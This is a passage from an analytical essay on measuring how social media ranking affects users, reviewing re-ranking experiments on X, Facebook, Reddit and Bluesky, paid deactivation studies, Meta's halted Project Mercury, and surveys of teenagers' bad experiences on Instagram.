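A visit then has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self is still interested. It loses interest after each item with probability 1 − q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net value of v − W. In the second phase the user would like to go, but each item keeps her there with probability p. The expected number of extra items is p + p² + p³ + …, which adds up to p/(1 − p). These items are worth nothing to the deliberate self, so each costs her W. Adding the two phases gives:

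session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The term p/(1 − p) lengthens the session and lowers its value. If the value would fall below zero, the deliberate self does not open the app. We can illustrate the effect by setting W to 1 and v to 1.3 and inventing numbers for the rest.

| | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Value to her |
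|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| More moreish (p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| More moreish still (p = 0.75) | 10 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Slightly beyond that (p = 0.8) | – | – | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| More lasting interest instead (p = 0, higher q) | 13 | 0 | 13 | 3.9 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, the user's sessions grow steadily from 10 items to 13, until she quits. Her sessions are longest exactly when a visit is worth nothing to her. This holds for any starting numbers, provided that only p changes and the app was worth opening to begin with, because session length rises with p and she keeps coming until the value of a visit reaches zero.

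The last row matters most for measurement. If a platform raised lasting interest, sessions would grow from 10 items to 13, as in the third row, but the value to the user would rise. Session length alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Better motives would not help, because the platform in the model already wants to make its users happy but misreads their behaviour.

Even in this model, more engagement can make a visit more valuable, because gripping items may also be more enjoyable. For example, if the value of an item rises with its moreishness as v = 1.3 + 0.4p, the value of a visit rises from 3 to 4 as sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11. It then falls, reaching zero at about 16.5 items. A law that banned any increase in engagement would also ban the increase from 10 items to 11, which makes the visit more valuable.

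The model shows that such a conflict is possible, but not how common it is. It also generously assumes that the user can judge in advance what a visit is worth on average. Someone who underestimates how long she will be stuck would keep opening an app that leaves her worse off, and sessions could then grow well past 13.

### Asking users what to rank by

If behaviour cannot reveal what users want on reflection, a platform could ask them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the values each post expressed, drawing on a standard psychological list of 19 basic values such as caring, achievement and novelty. Users set their own priorities through a questionnaire or a set of controls, and the system reordered their X feeds to match. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users saw the reordered feed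 beside X's own and could tell which was which, though this became harder when they combined several values.

The two rankings were almost unrelated. The researchers compared 188 pairs of feeds using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.06, which means the rankings put any two posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These experiments tested whether people recognised their values in a feed, not whether they felt better after a month of reading it.

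Telling a platform what you want also takes effort. El Malki and her co-authors built Bonsai, a system in which people describe in ordinary language the feed they want, and tested it with 15 Bluesky users over several weeks. Participants found relevant posts and filtered out toxic ones, but some struggled to design a feed. A study of 15 volunteers cannot show how the public would behave, but if even some volunteers find the task hard, most other people will probably keep the default feed. A law that only requires platforms to offer such controls may therefore change few feeds.

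### Ten days of altered feeds on X

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to tweets but did not change what anyone saw in daily use. A browser extension can also change what people see. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, describes how the extension captures the posts the platform sends, applies the experimental change, such as a new order, and displays the result on the platform's ordinary page.

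*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts initially made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. After three days of normal use, the extension altered some of the feeds for a week.

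A total of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the second, with 529 people, it added flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%. The researchers took the added posts from other participants' feeds because they didn't have access to all the posts on X.

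In short surveys inside the feed, people rated how they felt at that moment on a scale from 0 to 100. Showing fewer hostile posts lowered anger by about 5 points and sadness by nearly 4, and showing more raised both by similar amounts. Calm and excitement did not change. But when the researchers asked afterwards how often people had felt various emotions while reading social media that week, they found no significant difference. The feelings may have faded quickly, or a five-step scale from "never" to "all the time" may be too coarse to detect them. The same feed would therefore fail a rule based on anger in the moment but pass one based on the later survey.

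The main outcome was how warmly people felt towards the other political party, measured on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer". People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

The researchers found no significant change in time on X, daily sessions, reposts or likes, and concluded that any effect on engagement was probably small. Their data are also compatible with a larger effect. Users reposted 0.46% of posts when the extension demoted hostile ones, against 0.74% in the control group, a fall of 38%. The rate roughly doubled in the group that saw extra hostility. Chance could explain both differences in samples of this size, but no platform would consider them small if they were real, so the experiment leaves the loss of engagement from demoting hostile posts largely unknown.

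### Six months on three platforms

A larger team tested five rankings for longer. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a contest in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* in which researchers submitted designs for better feeds and a panel of experts judged them. The team tested three of the entries and two rankings of its own. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning. Another did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. A third inserted news from 95 credible sources with varied politics. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts that defied party stereotypes and the other with posts that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value.

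The extension worked on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The team randomly assigned each user to one ranking or to a control group. The control group's feeds also passed through the researchers' server but kept their original order. All feeds had the same half-second delay, so loading time could not explain differences between groups. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

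Wellbeing, measured with the World Health Organization's five-item index, did not change significantly. The index includes statements such as "I woke up feeling fresh and rested". The study was large enough to distinguish a shift of 0.027 SD from chance on another outcome. If the wellbeing scores were about as precise, a change of 0.05 SD, the harm margin in the example of a testable rule, would probably have shown up. However, this is evidence about political re-ranking, and none of the five designs tried to reduce compulsive scrolling or protect sleep.

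Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 SD. The team tested ten main outcomes, and even if nothing had changed, ten independent tests at the 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Two findings support a real effect: the estimates for all five rankings point the same way, and the size is similar to that in the earlier experiment on X. However, the five rankings shared a control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

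Users reported slightly worse recent experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The inserted news and the posts that defied stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility without a significant decline in reported experience. People may find it unpleasant to read more news, or more posts that contradict their picture of the other side. Under a rule that protected only users' reported experience, this decline would count as harm, even though people also came to regard their opponents slightly more favourably.

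Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. The paper's subtitle, *Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement*, therefore fits X better than the other two. The X result suggests that a platform's existing ranking does not always maximise time spent, so some improvements might be possible without reducing it. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary for general readers, the team says it does not know why the platforms differ.

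### Building the whole feed on Bluesky

An extension that reorders posts works with posts the platform has already selected. *Paper Skygest* (2026) points out that this makes it harder to promote content than to demote it. Bluesky, an open social network, avoids the problem by letting anyone build a feed for other users to adopt.

In a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, William Brady of Northwestern University and his co-authors randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, in imitation of X and Meta. The second was chronological. The third demoted toxic posts and very prolific posters, and promoted constructive posts. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*, the engagement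 feed raised the amount of moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed.

Enjoyment was the outcome closest to wellbeing. After the election, users of the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. The commercial-style ranking did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. By contrast, use dropped sharply at Twitter and Meta when those companies removed engagement ranking. Ranking may affect time spent more than it affects likes, or the researchers' version may have been much weaker than one that a large company has tuned for years. If it was weaker, the real systems could amplify outrage more than this experiment found.

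Users of the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which gave people on X a week of each timeline, found nearly the opposite pattern, with people's behaviour shifting more than their views of the news they were getting. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different perceptions over different periods, but their results make it risky to use behaviour as a measure of attitudes, or the reverse.

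### From a few thousand browsers to a whole platform

Browser tests don't change what people see on their phones, where most people use social media. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge recruited people who said they did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer. If someone was at that minimum and effects grew in proportion to exposure, an effect of 0.027 SD would become 0.09 SD once her phone feed changed too. The assumption of proportional growth is a guess, but the calculation shows how much a browser test could understate an effect. Tracking only desktop use could also distort measurements of time spent, because a user who switches to her phone looks the same as one who has lost interest. Martin Saveski, who worked on the X experiment, told Makin, a science journalist, that an app version would be technically harder but that the team was exploring it. He also mentioned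 wellbeing and mental health as possible targets for later studies.

The altered feeds still relied on engagement ranking. On Facebook, X and Reddit, the company's system chose the candidate posts, and the extension then rearranged, removed or added posts. The company's system could also keep learning from participants' clicks. These experiments therefore measure the effect of modifying an engagement-ranked feed. Removing predicted engagement from the value model could have a larger or different effect.

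The participants were also unusual. Of the 17,095 people who installed the Challenge's extension, little more than half kept it for a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, so they can still be compared, but that does not make the people who stayed typical. None of these experiments measured effects on children, since the participants were adults or voters.

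Everyone else on the platform also carried on as before. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects, because less polarised users share less polarising material and because publishers and politicians would adapt to a ranking that rewarded constructive posts. The Polish parties' reaction to Facebook's 2018 change makes such adaptation plausible. But Goodhart's law would apply here too, as some politicians would learn to write attacks that the software scored as compassionate or reasonable.

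A harm count can also fall because people use the platform less. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) uses a large experiment to simulate feeds in which random posts replace some of the algorithm's choices. With 60% of the feed random, the effect on toxic sharing came mainly from changes in what people chose to share. Above 80%, people shared far fewer toxic posts, but mainly because they engaged less with the platform. A rule that counted only toxic shares would not distinguish between these two effects, so it should also record the proportion of all shares that are toxic.

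Another weakness is that the experiments on X and Bluesky and the three-platform extension all ran during the 2024 American election season, when political posts were unusually common and people were unusually sensitive to them. In simulations reported in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), moving every user to a chronological feed reduced retweets on average but increased them in about a third of the months. A short test in one of those months would show the opposite of the average effect.

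The effect of switching feeds can also depend on which feed people used before. The same paper summarises a seven-week experiment by Gauthier and colleagues that randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Moving people onto the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions to the right, but moving people off it had no comparable effect, perhaps because they had already followed accounts the algorithm had shown them. A regulator who switched existing users to a chronological feed and found no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the algorithm had never affected them. New accounts would give a cleaner comparison, and a platform running its own year-long test could include them on both phones and computers.

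## Experiments that pay people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The largest re-ranking experiment found no significant change in wellbeing. A bigger intervention might produce one, and the biggest that researchers can easily make is to have people stop using the platform. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to close their accounts for some weeks and compare their mood with that of people who kept theirs.

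In an early experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. About 1.9 million users saw the recruitment adverts, 2,897 were randomised, and the main analysis covers 1,637. People who left spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 SD and their political views became less polarised, but they knew less about the news. Afterwards they used Facebook less and put a lower price on access to it, so the researchers suggested that conventional measures may overstate what users gain from it.

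### How the 2020 experiment worked

Two of those economists, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, reused parts of the design before the 2020 presidential election, this time with Meta's cooperation. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, report parallel experiments on the two platforms. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. The procedure had five steps:

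1. Meta put invitations at the top of the feeds of randomly drawn American adults. On Facebook, 10.6 million people received one and 673,388 clicked on it.
2. The researchers asked people what weekly payment they would accept to deactivate their account for one week or for six. Only those willing to leave for $25 a week could take part.
3. A random 27% of participants received an offer of $150 to stay away for six weeks. The other 73%, the control group, received an offer of $25 to stay away for just the first week.
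4. Meta deactivated the accounts and recorded who came back. Anyone who logged in early lost the payment.
5. The research organisation NORC surveyed participants before the deactivation and again from 4 November, the day after the election.

The main samples were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The control group also left for a week so that everyone would feel part of a study about deactivation. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

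The survey asked how much of the time in the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed and anxious, with five possible answers from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers reversed the scores for the two negative feelings and averaged the three answers into an index of emotional state. The answers correlate reasonably well with one another, but three questions are too few to diagnose depression, and none of them covers loneliness or sleep.

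Some people gave up the $150 and returned. On a typical day in those five weeks, 15% to 20% of the group that was supposed to be away used the platform, against about 90% of the control group. A simple comparison of the groups would therefore understate the effect of actually leaving. To correct for this, the researchers scored compliance as 1 for someone who never used the platform and 0 for someone who used it as often as the average control participant. In essence, the correction is:

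effect of leaving = difference in mood between the groups / difference in compliance between the groups

For Facebook the difference in compliance was 0.871. A difference in mood of about 0.052 SD would therefore give the published estimate of 0.060.

| Improvement after leaving, in SD | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional state index | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happier | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Less depressed | 0.039 | 0.026 |
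| Less anxious | 0.028 | 0.024 |

The Facebook result for the index is statistically solid. The Instagram result is statistically significant on its own, but not after correction for the 61 outcomes examined in the whole project, most of them political. On both platforms, the evidence is stronger for happiness than for anxiety, and the difference in anxiety could be due to chance. This matters for a rule about distress, because a platform could raise happiness without reducing anxiety.

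Leaving Facebook helped people aged 35 and over more than younger people. Leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 most, by 0.111 SD. The estimates for younger men and for older users of either sex were less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. The result for young women fits a common worry about Instagram, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and a test for differences among the four groups narrowly missed significance. Nobody under 18 took part, so a legislator who uses the figure to justify a limit for 15-year-olds is extrapolating.

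### Earlier experiments and a disputed meta-analysis

Allcott and Gentzkow's team found seven earlier randomised experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. Their precision-weighted average effect was 0.11 SD, nearly twice the new Facebook estimate. Individual results varied widely. A study of 151 people by Mosquera and colleagues found an improvement of 0.02 SD, too small to distinguish from zero, while a study of 140 people by Lambert and colleagues found 0.47 SD.

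Small samples may explain much of this variation, and perhaps the higher average too. The typical margin of error in the seven studies was about 0.14 SD either way. If the true effect is 0.06 SD, a study this precise can report a statistically significant improvement only when chance has more than doubled the estimate. If researchers or journals prefer to publish significant results, the published average will be too high.

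Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled experiments on reducing social media use and found no significant effect on mental health. Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt dispute this in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, published on After Babel. They attribute the null result to errors in effect sizes, sample sizes and study selection. Given their chapter in the World Happiness Report, they are hardly neutral, but others can easily check for errors of this kind. Even a correct null result would not show that the effect is zero, since a collection of small experiments can easily miss an effect of 0.06 SD.

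A second experiment as large as the 2020 one would be more useful than further debate about the small ones. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can replicate the 2020 collaboration, because both Meta and American politics have changed too much. He is probably right that Meta will not volunteer again. But a law could require a platform to take part, and a regulator would want an estimate for the current product anyway, not the 2020 version.

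Correlations are a poor substitute for these experiments. Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if they had no experiment, first by comparing heavier and lighter users and then by following the same people over time. Both methods gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions, sometimes showing a benefit where the experiment found a harm, or the reverse.

### Project Mercury

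Meta also planned a deactivation experiment. Lawyers for American school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat described it in a November court filing, *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed a study, code-named Project Mercury, that would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month. They planned to work with the survey company Nielsen and combine questionnaires with platform logs and smartphone-use data. According to the filing, they wanted to correct shortcomings in outside research, and one document described their design as "of much higher quality".

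In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project, saying that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers. Some staff disagreed. One wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and Nick Clegg asked whether the company could really attribute the whole effect to media conditioning.

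The lawyers give no sample size, effect size or margin of error, so readers cannot compare the pilot with the 0.060 SD of the academic study. They also chose quotations to support their case. When they filed, the underlying documents were not public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In December 2020 Meta told the US Senate that it could not determine whether greater use among teenage girls was correlated with more depression or anxiety. The lawyers call this a lie and cite the pilot, among other research, but their account does not show that any teenage girls took part in the pilot, which weakens the inference.

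In 2026 Meta lost jury trials in New Mexico and Los Angeles. The evidence included the halted pilot, which linked reduced Facebook use to less depression and anxiety, according to TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*. In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman won a total of $6 million from Meta and Google (Fortune, 2026). Jurors also saw a great deal of other evidence, so the verdicts do not validate the pilot, but they do give companies a reason to avoid such experiments. A rule that required the test and the publication of its result, instead of relying on voluntary research, would avoid this problem.

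### Whether expectations explain the result

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped Mercury because its method was flawed. In Bluesky comments that Morris quotes in *Allegations against Meta*, Stone argued that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better once they stopped using it, as in other deactivation studies. He said this result can't show anything about the actual effect of using Facebook, and called the problem "expectation effects".

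In a drug trial, the control group takes a sugar pill so that nobody knows who is getting the drug, but people who leave Facebook know that they have left. As Gentzkow told Nieman Lab (2024), "we don't have a sugar pill for Facebook." Participants' expectations can therefore produce what looks like an effect of the platform. Someone who has read that Facebook is depressing may feel relieved to be rid of it, or may feel no different and give the answer she thinks the researchers want.

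Asking people what they believe about Facebook before assigning them to groups, and finding that only those who think it harmful improve by leaving, would not show that their beliefs caused the improvement. The beliefs could simply be correct. A woman who lies awake after reading hostile comments will believe that Facebook is bad for her, and she will sleep better without it. Stone's description of the result fits her as well as it fits someone who has merely absorbed bad publicity. *Mindsets Matter*, a paper on Facebook's research website, takes up the related question of whether people's beliefs about Facebook alter the link between time spent on it and wellbeing.

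The 2020 design partly addresses the problem, since the control group also left for a week and had much the same reason to guess what the study was about. But people still knew whether they were leaving for one week or six. Two points count against Stone's explanation, though neither is decisive. Bad publicity about depression and anxiety should affect answers about those conditions most, yet happiness changed more than either. And the young women who felt better without Instagram answered the survey almost a year before newspapers reported Meta's internal research on teenage girls, although concern about young women and Instagram was already widespread by 2020.

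Expectations could therefore account for some of the 0.060 SD, and no one knows how much. Researchers who change only the ranking can avoid most of this uncertainty by not telling users which version they have.

### Whether a small average matters

Other critics accept the 2025 estimates but consider them too small to matter. Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025) takes this view, relying on a threshold of 0.21 SD that Ferguson uses to separate meaningful effects from trivial ones. The article also presents 0.038 as standard deviations, but in the paper it is points on the five-step answer scale, averaged over the three feelings and the two platforms. The average would change by that much if about 4 people in 100 moved one step, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often", and the rest gave the same answer as before.

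The average effect on one person is close to zero. Leaving Facebook would move someone from the 50th percentile of emotional state to the 52.4th, and leaving Instagram would move them to the 51.6th. These figures are a poor reason to advise someone to quit Facebook to treat depression.

But a threshold of 0.21 SD would treat as trivial some effects that most people take seriously. Allcott and colleagues cite a review of 419 trials in which nine kinds of psychological treatment improved wellbeing by 0.16 to 0.42 SD, averaging 0.27. At least one of the nine would fall below the threshold, as would the 0.09 SD gap in emotional state between graduates and non-graduates in the study's own sample. Leaving Facebook did about 22% as much good as the average treatment, and leaving Instagram about 15%.

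A better argument for a threshold is that a very large sample reduces the error due to chance but not bias. If expectations alone push answers up by 0.03 SD, an experiment with a million participants will measure that 0.03 SD very precisely, and the result will be statistically significant. That bias would make up a tenth of a measured effect of 0.3 SD, but half of a measured effect of 0.06 SD.

Whether the average matters also depends on how many people it covers. In the earlier example of a platform with 100 million users, 10% of them above a clinical cut-off, an improvement of 0.06 SD for everyone would bring about a million people below it. This assumes that the experiment's participants are representative of all users, which is doubtful. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, and they were more liberal and more politically active than users in general. The researchers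 weighted the results to correct for such differences, but they could not correct for differences they had no data on. People willing to leave for $25 a week may also be those who benefit least from the platform.

The average could also hide a large effect on a minority. An average improvement of 0.06 SD could mean that everyone improved by that much, or that a tenth of users improved by 0.6 SD while the rest stayed the same. That tenth would gain more than twice as much as they would from the average psychological treatment. Because a harm margin set on the average can't distinguish these cases, a rule would also have to limit the share of users who get worse by more than a stated amount, or set separate margins for groups such as young women.

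### Why leaving a platform does not test its ranking

Someone who deactivates Facebook loses its ranked feed, but also her groups, her event invitations, the like counts on her photos and the profiles of people she envies. Participants in the 2020 experiment could keep using Messenger and WhatsApp, so their private messages were mostly unaffected. The measured effect combines the loss of all the other features, some of which may be good for the user. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that the separate effects add up. In it, both platforms increase distress by 0.06 SD overall.

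| Effect on distress, in SD | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking | +0.12 | 0 |
| Groups and contact with friends | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Like counts and other people's profiles | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Whole service | +0.06 | +0.06 |

Suppose platforms A and B cause the same net harm, so a deactivation experiment would give the same result for both. Banning engagement ranking could still remove twice that harm on A, if the rest of A is beneficial, and none on B. The effect of leaving a platform therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of its ranking.

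Some evidence suggests that a service can do harm without any ranking. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used the staggered dates to compare students who had access with students who did not yet. Access worsened mental health by 0.085 SD. Facebook had no News Feed at the time, so the harm must have come from something else, perhaps from students comparing themselves with one another. This doesn't show that the ranking Facebook added later was harmless, but it does mean a platform could comply fully with a ban on engagement ranking and still make its users unhappy.

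The results also depend on what people do instead. Between a quarter and a third of participants in the 2020 experiment let the researchers track their phones for an extra payment. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones overall. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and filled the time with other apps, including TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter. The experiment therefore mostly compares one app with others, several of which also rank by predicted engagement. If all these rankings did equal harm per minute, switching between them would show no effect of ranking.

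Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference between heavier and lighter users in how much they gained by leaving. If the harm came only from time spent on the platform, heavier users should gain more, because they give up more time. Heavy users may also get more from the platform, or the experiment may have been unable to detect the difference, but the finding does not support a rule that uses minutes as a measure of harm.

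Friends who stay also affect the result. A student who is the only one in her class to leave Instagram may miss jokes and invitations that her classmates still get there, which would make leaving look worse than it would if everyone left. Friends can also soften the loss, for example by telling her what she has missed, which nobody could do if the whole class left. A limit on ranking applies to everyone at once, so one person's experience of leaving is a poor guide to its effects and could make them look better or worse than they are.

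A regulator could still use a deactivation experiment to test a rule about a whole service, such as a ban on increasing distress by more than 0.05 SD compared with not having the service. The platform could then choose what to change. But even the largest deactivation experiment ever run could not have shown whether Facebook had broken that rule, because its estimate has a margin of error of about 0.03 SD either way and the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.03 and 0.09 SD. The experiment was also expensive. Payments to the two main samples would have totalled about $2.1 million if everyone had stayed away as agreed. A platform that compares two rankings doesn't have to pay anyone to leave, so it can include far more participants.

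## Surveys of bad experiences on Instagram and other platforms

A 14-year-old's answers to three questions about mood may not reveal that a stranger sent her a sexual message last week, so researchers have to ask about such events directly. Instagram did so in 2021 with a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes it as a recurring survey of about 238,000 users, who answered questions about the previous seven days.

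Outsiders know about the results largely because of Arturo Béjar. He led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015, and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's wellbeing team after his teenage daughter and her friends repeatedly received unwanted sexual advances. He emailed early figures to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021, the day Frances Haugen testified to Congress (Fortune, 2023). Béjar told the Senate that Zuckerberg never replied (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023).

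| Experience in the past seven days, ages 13 to 15 | Early data in Béjar's email | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% |
| Was the target of bullying | 21.8% | – |
| Compared themselves negatively with others, or felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | more than 20% |
| Saw hostility towards someone over race, religion or identity | – | 26% |
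| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | – | about 8% |

The later figures for hostility and feeling worse come from the Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles*, and the later figure for self-harm comes from court documents. Instagram's researchers almost halved their estimate for unwanted advances, and Béjar does not explain why. The figure for comparison also fell by about half, though the two versions may not have asked the same question. Even 13% in a week is a lot of children. But under a law that set the limit at 15%, Instagram would have been in breach on the early figure and compliant on the later one. Such a law would therefore have to specify the wording and the statistical corrections as well as the limit.

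### Why Meta's published figures were so much lower

Meta publishes a different measure called prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that are of rule-breaking content. In its enforcement report for the third quarter of 2021, the company put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.05% to 0.06%, or five to six views in every 10,000. By contrast, Béjar's email gave the share of the youngest users who had been bullied in a week, which was more than a fifth.

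Part of the gap is arithmetic, because prevalence divides by views and the survey divides by people. Suppose a teenager sees 300 items a day, or 2,100 a week. At a prevalence of 0.05%, she would see about one bullying item a week on average. If every user had the same chance of meeting one at each view, the share who saw at least one in a week would be:

1 − 0.9995²¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.65

So 65% of users could see bullying every week on a platform where 99.95% of views are free of it. In reality, some users see far more of it than others, and prevalence doesn't show who they are. It also counts a view by the victim the same as a view by a bystander, so a cruel comment that only its target reads adds a single view to the total.

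The two measures also count different things. Béjar says that well over 90% of the problems people reported to Facebook before 2015 did not technically break its rules. In half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to outsiders. For example, a photograph of a party can be cruel to a classmate who wasn't invited. Other content is nasty but still permitted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quotes a complaint about a misogynistic comment that was "far from being policy violating" and whose author would move on to other profiles if blocked. A count of post views also misses anything sent in a private message.

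A regulator could learn little about bad experiences from counting the reports users make to the platform. In Béjar's 2021 figures, 51% of Instagram users had a bad experience in a given week, 1% of those reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience, 5,100 would report it and about 100 would see the content removed. These figures are weaker evidence of poor enforcement than they look, because much of the content broke no rule.

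Unlike a survey, prevalence doesn't depend on users' memories, and a second team can check the result by relabelling the same sample of posts. Its main weakness as a legal standard is that the company defines what counts as a violation. If Meta decided to permit a certain kind of insult, prevalence would fall even if users saw the same posts as before.

### Béjar's proposal and Meta's reply

Béjar wants the law to require every platform that many teenagers use to run a survey like Instagram's and publish the results each quarter, alongside its financial results. He argues that Meta gives staff incentives to improve the metrics it tracks, and that managers tend to dismiss criticism that does not correspond to any of those metrics. Publishing survey results on unwanted advances would give managers a number to track for that harm.

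His sample questions include "In the last 7 days, did you receive any unwanted sexual advances?" Platforms would break the answers down by age, gender and place, and would ask where on the service the event happened and what the person did next. He proposes only one precise target with a penalty. Regulators would penalise a company unless 90% of teenagers agreed that they know what to do when something bad happens and that doing it is helpful. A platform could meet this target while its rate of unwanted advances rose, so a rule meant to reduce the advances would need a separate limit on them.

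Béjar does not expect his reforms to affect revenue significantly, but he offers no estimate. A survey is cheap for a company that already runs many of them, but the changes needed to improve the results may be expensive. For example, Instagram staff had already considered capping how much beauty and fashion content from influencers a user would see, because teenagers said it made them feel bad about themselves. Such posts presumably hold people's attention, so a cap could reduce revenue.

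Users lose little privacy if the platform publishes only totals. But Béjar also wants people who describe a bad experience to get a useful response, and a platform cannot help a 13-year-old who answers yes without knowing who they are. An anonymous survey for the statistics and a separate button for asking for help would avoid this conflict.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone responded that the survey covered Instagram users worldwide and did not precisely define an unwanted advance. Both points are fair but limited. An American regulator would want American figures, but these could be higher or lower than the worldwide average. No list of forbidden phrases would capture what "unwanted" means, because that depends on the recipient. Still, comparing countries or age groups without a definition is risky, because a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old may not mean the same thing by an advance.

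### The Neely index

A company can reword or stop a survey it runs itself. The University of Southern California's Neely Center needs no platform's permission for its survey, which has asked American adults about their experiences on many platforms since March 2023. The center's *Social Media Index* (2023) describes a nationally representative sample of 1,965 people, whom researchers survey repeatedly. The questions cover whether users had personally experienced something that affected them negatively, seen content they considered bad for the world, learned something useful, or felt meaningfully connected to others. Facebook asked a similar question about content that was bad for the world in 2020, but its own executives decided what to do with the answers.

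The index shows little change over its first two years. In *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*, Motyl reports that by January 2025 Americans were using social media less, bad experiences were mostly holding steady, and good ones had become more common on some platforms. Steady rates are harder to interpret when use is falling, because if the people with the worst experiences leave, the rate among those who remain should drop even if the platform has not improved.

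The main question is also broad, covering anything negative that people personally witnessed or experienced, according to *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*. Someone who saw two strangers insult each other and someone who received a threat could both say yes. The sample of 1,965 also becomes small once researchers divide it by platform. If 600 respondents use a platform and 10% report a bad experience, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points either way, so a fall from 10% to 9% would be too small to detect reliably. The index could show that one large platform is much worse than another, but it would be too imprecise to test most product changes.

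It also leaves out everyone under 18. Outside surveys can reach them. Pew Research Center (2026), for example, compared teenagers' experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. A regulator could commission a larger survey of this kind, using Instagram's more specific questions.

### How far to trust the answers

People tend to remember striking events as more recent than they were, so they may report an unwanted advance from ten days ago as happening in "the last 7 days". Suppose that 10 users in 100 received an advance this week and another 10 received one only the week before. If three of the second group misdate theirs, the survey will show a rate of 13% instead of 10%. People also forget minor events, which lowers the reported rate. A seven-day window limits forgetting but makes misdating a relatively larger source of error.

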